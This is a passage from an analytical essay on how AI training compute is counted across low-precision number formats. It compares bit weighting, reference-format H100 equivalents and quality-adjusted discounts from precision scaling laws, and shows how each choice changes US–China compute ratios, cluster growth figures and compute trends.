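Even if bits measured hardware perfectly, they might not measure how much a model learns. Bit weighting treats two 4-bit operations as equal to one 8-bit operation. This ratio comes from the length of the numbers, and no experiment on training supports it. Two FP4 multiplications might contribute less to a model than one FP8 multiplication if rounding errors interfere with learning, or nearly twice as much if training tolerates the errors well.

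The small loss gap that NVIDIA reported for Nemotron 3 Ultra suggests that an FP4 operation is worth nearly as much as a BF16 one, at least for that model and method. This follows if training in the two formats produces nearly equal models from the same number of operations. Weighting by bits would count an FP4 operation as only a quarter of a BF16 one.

Switching from BF16 to FP8 doubles the peak speed of an H100 but leaves its bit-weighted score unchanged. Developers who take on the extra engineering to switch presumably expect a better model, or the same model for less money, and bit weighting doesn't count that benefit. This is an advantage when estimating how much hardware a developer has, but a serious omission when predicting what the developer's next model can do.

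### How much the choice changes the US lead over China

IFP published a report on chip exports in December 2025, while the US government was deciding whether to let NVIDIA sell the H200 to China. IFP estimated how much more computing power the US would get than China from the AI chips produced in 2026, assuming no exports or smuggling. The US would get 21 times as much if NVIDIA's Blackwell chips were rated at their FP8 speed, and 49 times as much if they were rated at their FP4 speed. An earlier IFP report used TPP and estimated 31 times as much.

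The gap between 21 and 49 comes entirely from the choice of format. IFP measures every chip against a B300 running in FP8. When it includes FP4, each B300 counts as three, because it is three times as fast in that format. China gains nothing from this change because Huawei's chips do not support 4-bit arithmetic.

IFP's assumptions make it possible to reconstruct the change. NVIDIA's chips account for 63 percent of US production, and IFP treats all of them as capable of FP4. It treats another 7 percent as capable of 4-bit arithmetic, which is about half of Google's output of TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's own AI chips). If the NVIDIA share triples, the TPU share doubles and the remaining 30 percent stays the same, the US total rises by a factor of

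0.63 × 3 + 0.07 × 2 + 0.30 = 2.33

and 21 × 2.33 is 49. The TPU share represents inference, because those chips' 4-bit integer format is of little use for training. Leaving it at its 8-bit speed would reduce the ratio to about 47.

TPP gives a number in between because it counts an FP4 operation as half an FP8 operation. A B300 then counts as 1.5 times its FP8 speed instead of three times. Applying this factor to NVIDIA's 63 percent raises the ratio from 21 to about 28, fairly close to the 31 in the earlier report.

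IFP mostly uses FP8, for two reasons. First, leading developers used FP8 more than FP4 even on Blackwell chips, and IFP knew of none that had used Blackwell's extra FP4 speed to train a large model. Second, older chips can get part of FP4's benefit in inference. A Hopper chip can store a model's weights in FP4, which saves memory and bandwidth, and convert them to FP8 for the arithmetic. Comparing FP4 on Blackwell with FP8 on Hopper therefore exaggerates Blackwell's practical advantage.

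IFP argues that TPP can mislead when used to compare chips of different generations, because it treats speeds in different formats as directly comparable. A B300 has 3.4 times the TPP of an H200, but is only 2.3 times as fast in FP8 or BF16. The larger ratio is right only if developers use the B300's FP4 circuits and two FP4 operations are worth exactly one FP8 operation, neither of which can be inferred from the chip's specifications.

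This criticism is persuasive for training in 2025, but the case for FP8 depends on which formats developers use, and that can change quickly. NVIDIA has since pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra in NVFP4. If others follow, an FP8 comparison will understate the lead of whoever has more chips with fast FP4. IFP anticipated this by publishing both figures, 49 for full use of FP4 and 21 for none, so readers can choose a number in between. This is more informative than the single TPP ratio of 31, which doesn't show how much it depends on FP4.

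### H100 equivalents

Epoch AI also uses an 8-bit reference, but expresses it in units of a familiar chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the H100 equivalents (H100e) of a group of chips are

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak dense 8-bit speed / H100's peak dense 8-bit speed)

where the 8-bit format can be FP8 or the integer format INT8. For example, Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million.

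Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because most people find chip counts easier to grasp than operations per second. It chose 8 bits because it understands that 8-bit formats are now widely used for inference, and for training at major AI companies. It adds that using a different bit width, or using TPP instead, would usually give the same ratios between chips, since peak speed tends to double when the number of bits halves.

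xAI's Colossus cluster shows when that holds. By IFP's count, it had 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 GB200s in June 2025. The table gives the Hopper chips' share of its total computing power, along with the share they would have had if the newer chips had been GB300s:

| Method | With 30,000 GB200s | With 30,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 as reference format | 73% | 73% |
| Bit-weighted (TPP) | 73% | 64% |
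| Each chip's fastest format, one for one | 57% | 47% |

Bit weighting and an FP8 reference give identical results for GB200s but different results for GB300s, because GB300s have the B300's extra FP4 speed. Such exceptions are no longer rare, since Epoch AI reported that the B300 alone made up most of the computing capacity NVIDIA was selling. A B300 counts as 2.3 H100e, the same as a B200, but as 3.4 H100s by TPP.

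Older chips cause a different problem, since some gain no speed from 8-bit arithmetic. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses each chip's highest speed in any format with 8 or more bits. Google's TPU v4 is no faster in 8 bits than in 16, and the unit counts in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* imply that it is worth 0.14 H100e, whereas it would be worth 0.28 in a 16-bit comparison. The H100e unit therefore halves the value of a TPU v4 relative to an H100 for any developer who trains in BF16 on both.

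For other chips, the 8-bit speed is not public. Huawei has not published one for its Ascend 910C, so You and colleagues assume that the chip is twice as fast in INT8 as in 16 bits. They therefore count roughly 600,000 of these chips from 2025 as about 460,000 H100e. The assumption is plausible but unconfirmed, and much of the estimate of China's domestic computing power depends on it. If INT8 were no faster than 16 bits on this chip, they would count as about half as many H100e.

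Epoch AI has also used "H100 equivalents" in another sense. In its database of AI supercomputers, it divides a machine's highest speed in 32, 16 or 8 bits by the H100's FP8 speed, and warns that the result "isn't a well defined measurement". The two definitions agree for most recent chips, but readers of a chart that uses the term still need to check how its author calculated the figures.

### What happens when the reference format changes

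A reference format is useful only while it resembles the formats developers use. BF16 was a natural choice when large training runs used 16-bit numbers, and FP8 became a reasonable one when major companies adopted it. If FP4 becomes standard, analysts will have to either keep an outdated reference or switch to a new one.

Changing the reference would be harmless if every chip sped up by the same factor from one format to the next. All the numbers in a series would then change in proportion, and the growth rate would stay the same. The speeds of recent NVIDIA chips do not behave that way:

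| GPU | BF16 speed (H100 = 1) | FP8 speed (H100 = 1) | FP4 speed (B200 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | none |
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1 |
| B300 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 3.9 |

A series that switched from BF16 to FP8 before Rubin would show no jump at the switch, because the H100, B200 and B300 have the same relative speeds in both formats. But it would show Rubin as 8.8 times as fast as an H100, instead of 4.0 times as in BF16. Switching from FP8 to FP4 causes more trouble, because the B300 gains a 50 percent lead over the B200 and the H100 drops out of the series.

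An analyst could fill the gap by substituting the H100's FP8 speed, as IFP does for Hopper chips in its FP4 estimate. This makes sense for comparing chips' top speeds, but the series then no longer has a single reference format. The 6.8-fold growth it shows from an H100 to a B300 includes a threefold gain from moving to FP4, which the method was meant to exclude.

US export controls made such a change in 2006. Until then, they rated computers by composite theoretical performance, which also counted operations on short numbers. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with adjusted peak performance, so that short operations would no longer inflate the scores. The new measure counted only floating-point additions and multiplications of 64 bits or more. It also applied weighting factors, because the old formula had rated computers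 built from cheap standard processors as highly as specialised supercomputers.

After the change, old scores could not be compared directly with new ones. The old scores combined operations of several lengths, so converting one to the new measure required the computer's 64-bit speed. The new reference format was also poorly suited to later AI chips, which do most of their work in 16 bits or fewer. For those chips, US regulators returned to counting short operations, this time weighting each by its bit length.

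Bit weighting avoids this kind of formal break because its formula already covers any new format. FP4 could enter the TPP calculation without amending the rule or changing older chips' scores. But the format that gives a chip its highest score can still change from one chip to the next. The TPP scores of the B200 and B300 look like part of a continuous series, although only FP4 accounts for the increase between them.

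If analysts change the reference format, they can limit the disruption by publishing the old and new series side by side for the years in which they overlap, and by recording each chip's speed in every format. Anyone can then recalculate the series with a different reference. For past training runs, a record of the GPU-hours and chip models would allow the same recalculation, even if the developer never disclosed the number format.

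## The case for discounting operations by the model quality they buy

Quality-adjusted counting converts a low-precision training run into the amount of BF16 compute that would have reached the same loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next token. If a run used 10²⁴ FP4 operations and a BF16 run could have reached the same loss with 7 × 10²³, the FP4 run counts as 7 × 10²³ BF16 operations, so each FP4 operation counts as 0.7.

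The main reason for tracking training compute, for OpenAI and for Erben and colleagues, was that it indicates how capable a model is. For that purpose, an operation that contributes less to the model should add less to the total. Discounting operations by model quality also separates formats that the other methods treat alike. MXFP4 and NVFP4 both use 4-bit numbers and run at the same speed on Blackwell chips, but NVFP4 has given lower losses.

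None of the databases, laws and export rules described so far discounts operations by their effect on model quality. The idea comes from research on scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. Some of these formulas now also include the number format.

### Low precision as a smaller model

The best-known scaling law is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

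L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are positive constants fitted to experiments. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how large the model and dataset become, because text is partly unpredictable.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added number formats to this law after pretraining 465 small models at 3 to 16 bits. They treat a low-precision model as if it had fewer parameters. Their law replaces N with an effective parameter count:

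N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

P_w, P_a and P_kv are the numbers of bits used for the weights, the activations (the values that pass between layers) and the attention cache. Each γ is a fitted constant that measures how sensitive the corresponding part of the model is to rounding. If all three parts use P bits, the formula simplifies to roughly N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³, where γ is now the average of the three constants.

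A low-precision run with N parameters reaches the same loss as a high-precision run with N_eff parameters and the same amount of data, D, so it can be counted as 6 × N_eff × D operations instead of 6 × N × D. With γ set to 4 for illustration, N_eff is 95 percent of N at 16 bits, 65 percent at 8 bits and 25 percent at 4 bits. An 8-bit operation would then count as 0.68 of a 16-bit operation, and a 4-bit operation as 0.27.

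Kumar and colleagues also looked for the best training precision. They measured a run's compute as (6/16) × N × D × P, which is bit-weighted counting scaled so that a 16-bit operation counts as one. Under this measure, the best precision gives the most effective parameters per bit. It does not depend on the amount of compute, so small and large runs should use the same format. They estimated the optimum at 7 to 8 bits and warned that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large. If a developer fixes the model's size in advance, however, the best precision rises slowly with compute.

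These estimates have a narrow basis. The fits came from models of at most 220 million parameters that used integer formats and rounded numbers only in the forward pass. In tests with floating-point formats on models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, the predictions held up well until precision fell to 4 bits, the level now most in dispute. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports significant deviations from the formula in low-bit floating-point runs and proposes a different law, under which adding data to a low-precision run eventually makes the model worse.

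The optimal precision also fell when researchers found better ways to round. *QuEST* (2025) uses a similar multiplier on the parameter count, fitted to models of 30 to 800 million parameters. It puts the best precision for its own method at around 4 bits, so the estimate of 7 to 8 bits depends partly on the training method.

### Separate factors for parameters and data

Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, developed a method for training with MXFP4 in all three matrix multiplications of a layer. Their scaling law has one efficiency factor for the forward pass and another for the backward pass:

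L = (A / (N × eff_N)^α + B / (D × eff_D)^β)^γ + E

Here γ is a fitted exponent, unrelated to the sensitivity constants above. The factor eff_N depends on the format of the forward pass, where rounding limits what the model can represent and so reduces the effective number of parameters. The factor eff_D depends on the format of the backward pass, where rounding distorts the updates, so the model learns less from each token, as if it had seen fewer tokens. Both factors equal 1 at full precision.

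For Quartet, the fitted factors were 0.64 for parameters and 0.94 for tokens. An MXFP4 run reaches the same loss as a full-precision run that has 64 percent of its parameters and 94 percent of its tokens. That smaller run takes 0.64 × 0.94 = 60 percent of the operations, so each MXFP4 operation would count as 0.60 of a full-precision one. For LUQ-INT4, the best of the earlier 4-bit methods that Castro and colleagues tested, the factors were 0.50 and 0.15, and an operation would count as less than 0.08. Both methods use four bits per number, so bit weighting would give their operations the same value.

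FP4 can still be worth using despite a 40 percent discount if it is fast enough. Castro and colleagues compare formats at equal computing time for training and for the forward pass, which also determines the cost of running the finished model. If FP4 is twice as fast as FP8, an all-FP4 run can train twice the parameters on the same number of tokens in the same time. Once the efficiency factors are applied, it has 1.28 times the effective parameters and 0.94 times the effective tokens of an all-FP8 run.

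That exchange helps most when a model has plenty of data for its size, because the parameter term then makes up most of the reducible loss. By this calculation, popular models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 were trained on enough tokens per parameter that FP4 might have been the best choice. But that conclusion depends on FP4 being much faster than FP8. The best speedup over FP8 that Castro and colleagues measured for their own code was 1.8-fold, which would make an hour of FP4 training worth only about 8 percent more than an hour of FP8 (1.8 × 0.60 = 1.08). They also fitted the two factors on models with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest Llama 3.

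### Errors that more training does not remove

In both laws so far, a developer can make up for low precision by adding parameters or data. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that part of the damage is permanent. Their law adds two constants to the one from Quartet:

L = (A / (ρ_N × N)^α + B / (ρ_D × D)^β)^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

The factors ρ_N and ρ_D serve the same purpose as eff_N and eff_D. The new terms ε_f and ε_b are errors from the forward and backward passes, and they do not change with scale.

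A toy example shows how such an error can arise. Suppose a model has a single weight whose best value is 0.25, but the forward pass rounds it to a whole number, so the best available value is 0. Training updates an unrounded master copy, but calculates each update from the rounded weight. While the weight rounds to 0, each update raises the master copy a little. Once the copy passes 0.5, the weight rounds to 1, and the next update lowers the copy by three times as much. The rounded weight repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0 forever, and the average loss stays higher than if the weight were fixed at 0.

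Kim and colleagues trained 375 models with 280 to 910 million parameters in combinations of BF16, MXFP8 and NVFP4. They fitted the law to smaller models or shorter runs and used it to predict the larger or longer ones. The mean squared error was 1.6 to 4.4 times lower than with the Quartet law. In the same kind of test on 84 published runs from the Quartet experiments, the error was up to 11 times lower.

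For one NVFP4 method, ρ_N was 0.92, ρ_D was 1.00 and the two permanent errors totaled 0.023. Even permanent errors this small waste a larger share of compute as the rest of the reducible loss shrinks. The table applies the fitted law to three runs, assuming NVFP4 in every block of the model. The last column gives the BF16 compute that would reach the same loss, as a share of the operations performed.

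| Model and data | Operations | Relative loss gap | Value of one NVFP4 operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.0% | 0.77 |
| 9 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 1.6 × 10²² | 0.9% | 0.53 |
| 91 billion parameters, 3 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.9% | 0.21 |

The loss gap barely changes from row to row, yet the discount grows from about a quarter to about four-fifths. The lower rows are far outside the range of the experiments, so their exact values are unreliable. But if the law has the right form, no fixed discount can be correct for both small and large runs.

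Contrary to Kumar and colleagues, Kim and colleagues calculate that the best precision rises with the compute budget. They assume that MXFP8 is 1.8 times as fast as BF16 and NVFP4 three times as fast, and find that the forward pass should switch from NVFP4 to MXFP8 at around 10²⁰ FLOP and the backward pass at around 5 × 10²² FLOP. Frontier runs are hundreds of times larger than the higher threshold, so on these assumptions FP4 would be a poor choice for them. Under the Quartet law, however, FP4 is the better choice for Llama 3.

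In *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models of 10 to 324 million parameters, and their fitted gap between FP4 and BF16 shrinks as compute grows. This does not rule out a permanent error, because the gap also shrinks under the law with permanent errors, from 0.032 in the first row of the table to 0.024 in the last. The value of an FP4 operation depends on whether the gap shrinks as fast as the reducible loss does, and a sweep over small models can hardly settle that. Theory offers little help so far. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes the understanding of low-precision scaling as "predominantly empirical".

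### Converting a loss gap into compute

Most reports on low-precision training give only a relative loss gap. An analyst can convert it into compute with a scaling law for ordinary training. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the Chinchilla law to 240 data points that they reconstructed from a chart by Hoffmann and colleagues, whose own fitting program had stopped too early. The refit is

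L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of the original Chinchilla model, this gives

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

The irreducible loss is 92 percent of the total. Only the remaining 0.157, or 7.9 percent, falls with more compute, and it falls slowly. If a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is −0.178 here. Doubling the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by 12 percent but the total loss by only 0.9 percent.

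This is why small gaps are expensive. If a low-precision run ends with a relative loss gap g, and r is the reducible share of the BF16 loss, the equivalent share of BF16 compute is

(1 + g / r)^(−1/0.178)

A gap of 0.4 percent gives (1 + 0.004 / 0.079)^(−5.6) = 0.76, which discounts the run's compute by 24 percent. A gap of 1 percent gives 0.51, a discount of 49 percent. The example's 5.9 × 10²³ operations would count as 4.5 × 10²³ with the smaller gap and 3.0 × 10²³ with the larger one.

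The answer depends on the irreducible loss, E, which is hard to measure because no experiment reaches it. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E with a standard error of 0.03, almost a fifth of the reducible loss in this example. The table shows how the answer changes if E is wrong by that much while the total loss and the exponent stay the same, and what the original fit by Hoffmann and colleagues would give.

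| Fit | Reducible share of loss | Compute lost to a 0.4% gap | Compute lost to a 1% gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit | 7.9% | 24% | 49% |
| Refit, E higher by 0.03 | 6.4% | 29% | 56% |
| Refit, E lower by 0.03 | 9.5% | 21% | 43% |
| Original fit | 11.8% | 19% | 41% |

"A quarter" and "a half" are therefore reasonable round numbers for a run of this size, but they are too low for larger runs, where less of the loss is reducible. Under the refit, the reducible share is 3.7 percent for a run with 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, which takes a hundred times the compute. The same gaps would then be equivalent to losing 44 and 74 percent of the compute.

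All of these figures also assume that the Chinchilla formula has the right functional form. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula. In one set of tests, it cut the error in predicting larger models or longer runs by more than half, but it was only slightly more accurate when model size and run length increased together.

By the refit, an FP4 operation in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra is worth about three-quarters as much as a BF16 one, even though the average gap of up to 0.4 percent seems to make them nearly equal. That would reduce the model's 6.6 × 10²⁴ pretraining operations to 5.0 × 10²⁴. This estimate is rough, because the refit describes models that use all their parameters for every token, and Nemotron 3 Ultra uses a tenth of them.

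### A direct measurement

In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA compared two 4-bit formats, NVFP4 and MXFP4, by how many training tokens each needed to reach the same loss. It first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens in each format and in BF16, keeping the last eight blocks of the 4-bit models in BF16. The training loss was about 1.5 percent above BF16 with NVFP4 and about 2.5 percent above it with MXFP4. NVIDIA then trained the MXFP4 model on up to 1.5 trillion tokens and found that it needed 1.36 trillion, or 36 percent more, to match the NVFP4 model's validation loss (the loss on text held out from training). An MXFP4 operation was thus worth 1/1.36, or about 74 percent, of an NVFP4 operation.

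The refit predicts that much more data would be needed. For a model of this size, closing a gap of one percentage point by adding data would take about 2.1 times the tokens, which would make an MXFP4 operation worth less than half an NVFP4 one. Adding 36 percent more tokens would lower the loss by only 0.44 percent. Even the original Chinchilla fit, which is more favorable to low precision, predicts 1.6 times the tokens.

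Several differences could explain the disagreement. The gap of one percentage point comes from rounded training losses, while the token comparison uses validation loss. If the validation gap was smaller, fewer extra tokens would have closed it. NVIDIA's model also combines attention with Mamba-2 layers, and its training data included curated and synthetic text. For the refit to agree with the measurement, the part of the loss that more data can remove would have to be about 9 percent of the total, but it is 4 percent in the refit. A figure of 9 percent is plausible for a different dataset, because the refit's constants may not carry over.

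The measurement is more direct, but it is a single comparison of two formats, neither of which is BF16. If its rate of 36 percent more tokens per percentage point held elsewhere, a gap of 0.4 percent would be equivalent to losing about 12 percent of the compute, and a gap of 1 percent to losing about 26 percent, roughly half of what the refit gives at 70 billion parameters. The discount for a given gap is therefore uncertain by about a factor of two, even before considering larger runs.

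Some comparisons are clear despite this uncertainty. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares several ways to run the same FP4 training. One keeps the last four blocks in BF16, processes 27,100 tokens per second on each GPU and reaches a final loss 0.87 percent above BF16's. A custom NVFP4 version processes 32,500 tokens per second, but its final loss is 2.69 percent above BF16's. If operations are counted one for one, the custom version performs 20 percent more compute per hour. However, at NVIDIA's measured rate, the lenient one, it would need about 75 percent more tokens to match the slower version's loss, so the slower version is the better use of the chips.

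### The discount keeps changing

Critics of quality adjustment can object that no format has a fixed discount, because the gap to BF16 depends on the training method, the model and the data. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared NVFP4 methods on two models, each trained on 1 trillion tokens. The best method reduced the gap by 0.24 percentage points on an 8-billion-parameter model, to just under 1.2 percent, and by 0.36 points on a mixture-of-experts model, to about 0.8 percent. For the smaller model, the refit would lower the discount from about 46 to 40 percent, even though the format and the bits per number stayed the same.

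The gap also changes during a run. Agrusa and colleagues saw it widen when the learning rate (the size of each update) fell towards the end of training, and a switch to higher-quality data temporarily widened it for their best method. Short tests can also be misleading, because weaker methods often looked better at first and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

Runs that change format partway through are also hard to discount. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a model trained in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens and then in BF16 up to a total of 6 trillion. NVIDIA had found that such a switch late in training narrows the loss gap. If the final model matches one trained entirely in BF16, its FP4 operations should count in full. The same operations would have counted for less if the developers had stayed with FP4 to the end. An operation's value then depends on what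 the developers do later, so nobody can calculate it until the run ends.

Supporters can reply that a weight of one is also an estimate, and a wrong one whenever low precision raises the loss. A range such as 0.5 to 0.9 for current FP4 methods would be less precise but probably closer to the truth. This is a fair answer for a researcher who wants to predict capability, but it is less useful for a regulator, who needs one number that developers can calculate in advance and that does not change when someone publishes a better rounding method.

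### Missing data and what the loss leaves out

Developers of closed models rarely publish their loss gaps, and many may not know them. Measuring the gap directly means training the same model again in BF16, which costs at least as much as the original run. NVIDIA has done this for models of 8 and 12 billion parameters (with FP8 as the baseline for the larger one), but a developer has little reason to repeat its largest run in a slower format. Outsiders have to estimate the discount from smaller open models, although it may grow with scale.

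A developer's choice of number format can set rough limits on the discount. If FP4 makes a run twice as fast as BF16, a developer who wants the best model for its money should choose FP4 only if it expects each FP4 operation to be worth at least half a BF16 operation. The quality-adjusted total would then lie between half the raw count and the full count. This assumes that the developer judged the quality gap correctly and had no other reason to choose FP4, such as making the finished model cheaper to run.

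Loss may also be the wrong measure of quality. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model ended with a loss slightly more than 1.5 percent higher in NVFP4 than in FP8. Under the refit, a gap that size would discount the compute by more than half. Yet the NVFP4 version scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the FP8 version scored 62.62 percent. Each version did better on some of the other tests. Benchmarks are noisy and may miss a real difference. But if the discount is meant to predict what a model can do, these results suggest that a discount based on loss is too large.

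### Mixing compute with algorithmic progress

Training compute is useful partly because researchers can compare it with the quality of the resulting models to estimate how much algorithms have improved. Quality-adjusted counting includes some of that improvement in the compute total. When Agrusa and colleagues reduced the gap on their 8-billion-parameter model, the refit would have raised the run's compute total by about 10 percent, although the number of training operations was the same. An analyst who used the adjusted totals to measure algorithmic progress would miss this gain, and one who added a separate estimate of progress could count it twice.

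The defence of the discount is that rounding errors affect the operation itself, whereas better data or a better architecture affects how well a developer uses it. This argument holds for the number format but not for the methods that make FP4 training succeed, such as random rounding, rotations that spread out large values and choosing which layers stay in BF16. These methods are algorithms, and the size of the discount depends on them.

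A tracker could avoid the problem by fixing one training method for each format and keeping its discount unchanged, so that later improvements count as algorithmic progress. The series would be consistent but would gradually stop measuring the quality that developers obtain. Alternatively, the tracker could publish the raw count, the formats and any known loss gap separately. Readers could then apply a discount to predict capability or use the raw count to study algorithms.

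## How the choice of count changes the growth that new clusters appear to deliver

A change of number format can look like faster progress in hardware. A data centre full of GB300s has either 1.7 times or 10 times the computing capacity of one full of H100s, when each draws one gigawatt, depending on which formats an analyst compares. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, NVIDIA first shipped the H100 in late 2022 and the B300, the GPU in GB300 systems, in mid-2025.

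### Chips per gigawatt

Epoch AI estimates the power behind a training run by multiplying each chip's rated power by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other needs of the building. For the H100, which is rated at 700 watts, this gives

700 W × 1.82 × 1.08 = 1.38 kW

so one gigawatt supports about 727,000 H100s.

The GB300 needs a different server factor. The 1.82 comes from NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server that draws 10.2 kilowatts although its eight GPUs are rated at only 5.6 kilowatts in total. Epoch AI lists the B300 at 1,400 watts, and the same factor would put it at 2.75 kilowatts. That is probably too high, because the processors, fans and network cards in a server don't need twice as much power when the GPUs do. IFP gives a maximum of 15.1 kilowatts for a server with eight B300s, which leads to

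15.1 kW / 8 × 1.08 = 2.04 kW

and about 491,000 GPUs per gigawatt. This is still an approximation, since GB300s usually come in racks of 72 that are built differently. At 2.75 kilowatts each, the site would hold only 363,000 GPUs, and its total speed in every format would be 26 percent lower.

Real sites are in the same range. Epoch AI puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre at the equivalent of 700,000 H100s and 1.1 gigawatts, or about 640,000 H100 equivalents per gigawatt, compared with 727,000 for the hypothetical H100 site and 1.24 million for the GB300 site.

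### Comparing the two sites

Multiplying the number of GPUs by NVIDIA's dense peak speeds gives the following totals, in exaFLOP/s:

| One-gigawatt site | GPUs | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 727,000 | 720 | 1,440 | none |
| GB300 | 491,000 | 1,230 | 2,450 | 7,360 |
| GB300 relative to H100 in BF16 | 0.68× | 1.7× | 3.4× | 10.2× |

Only the 1.7 compares the two sites in the same format. Comparing them in FP8 gives the same result, because 2,450 is also 1.7 times 1,440. The figure of 10.2 combines four changes:

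0.675 × 2.53 × 2 × 3 = 10.2

The new site has about a third fewer GPUs, but each is 2.53 times as fast in BF16. Moving from BF16 to FP8 doubles the speed, and moving from FP8 to FP4 triples it. This combined factor of six does not depend on the estimate of power per GPU.

Comparing the sites by cost instead of power gives a similar gap. IFP estimates that a cluster of Blackwell chips provides about 1.5 times as much training compute per dollar as a cluster of H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. That estimate counts FP8 operations for both clusters. Counting FP4 operations for the Blackwell cluster instead would triple the ratio to about 4.5.

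The two chips first shipped a little under three years apart, so a 1.7-fold gain per gigawatt works out to about 1.2-fold a year, and a 10.2-fold gain to about 2.3-fold a year. The lower rate is much closer to the longer-term trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year, while their power needs doubled every year. Performance per watt therefore grew roughly 1.3-fold a year. Most of the sharp acceleration that would appear in a comparison of the H100 site in BF16 with the GB300 site in FP4 comes from the change in format.

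### A 100-day training run under each method

Suppose each site spends 100 days training one model and achieves 35 percent of its peak speed in the format used. The H100 site, in BF16, would perform

7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10⁶ s × 0.35 = 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

In about 90 days, the old site would perform about four times the training compute of Grok 4 in BF16. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Over the same period, the GB300 site would perform 3.7 × 10²⁷ operations in BF16, 7.4 × 10²⁷ in FP8 or 2.2 × 10²⁸ in FP4. The old site would match Grok 4's total in 23 days in BF16, and the new site would match it in just over two days in FP4.

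The table shows how the runs would compare under each counting method. It assumes that all operations are in the named format, and that an FP4 operation counts as 0.5 to 0.9 of a BF16 operation under quality-adjusted counting. The reference-format row uses FP8 and measures the run in H100-hours.

| Method | H100 site, BF16 | GB300 site, FP8 | GB300 site, FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-for-one | 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.4 × 10²⁷ (3.4×) | 2.2 × 10²⁸ (10.2×) |
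| Bit-weighted | 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP × bits | 5.9 × 10²⁸ (1.7×) | 8.9 × 10²⁸ (2.6×) |
| Reference-format | 1.7 billion H100-hours | 3.0 billion (1.7×) | 3.0 billion (1.7×) |
| Quality-adjusted | 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | up to 7.4 × 10²⁷ (up to 3.4×) | 1.1 to 2.0 × 10²⁸ (5.1× to 9.2×) |

The growth ratio for the FP4 run ranges from 1.7 to 10.2 depending on how operations are counted, even though the GPUs, power and 100-day duration stay the same. The bit-weighted ratio is higher for FP4 than for FP8 only because of Blackwell Ultra's extra FP4 speed.

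The quality-adjusted row is the least certain, because these runs are far larger than any experiment behind the discounts. If the discount were 0.21, the value that the law from Kim and colleagues gives for a much smaller run, the FP4 run would be worth only 2.1 times the old site's BF16 run. The developer would then do better to train in FP8, if that format reduced quality only slightly.

Assuming that every format reaches 35 percent of its peak also probably overstates the operations in an FP4 run, since some of its layers stay in BF16 and don't get faster. If the FP4 run reached only 20 percent of its peak, it would perform 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations, and the one-for-one ratio would fall from 10.2 to 5.8.

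### One-time steps and lasting trends

Even when a developer gets the full speed of a new format, the gain happens only once. After everyone has moved from BF16 to FP8, further growth has to come from more chips, faster chips, longer runs or another format. A growth rate measured during the move will be too high to use as a forecast.

If a change of format multiplies the number of operations by k over T years, it contributes a factor of k^(1/T) to each year's growth. Growth without it is then

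g / k^(1/T)

where g is the measured annual growth. A doubling over two years contributes 2^(1/2) = 1.41 a year.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six. If a new format accounted for a doubling of measured compute over two years, or a factor of 1.41 a year, the remaining growth would be 5 / 1.41 = 3.5 times a year. The next table applies the formula to three format changes at peak speed.

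| Change of format | Total gain | Growth without it, if spread over 2 years | Growth without it, if spread over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 to FP8 on an H100 | 2× | 3.5× a year | 4.4× a year |
| BF16 to FP4 on a GB200 | 4× | 2.5× a year | 3.8× a year |
| BF16 to FP4 on a GB300 | 6× | 2.0× a year | 3.5× a year |

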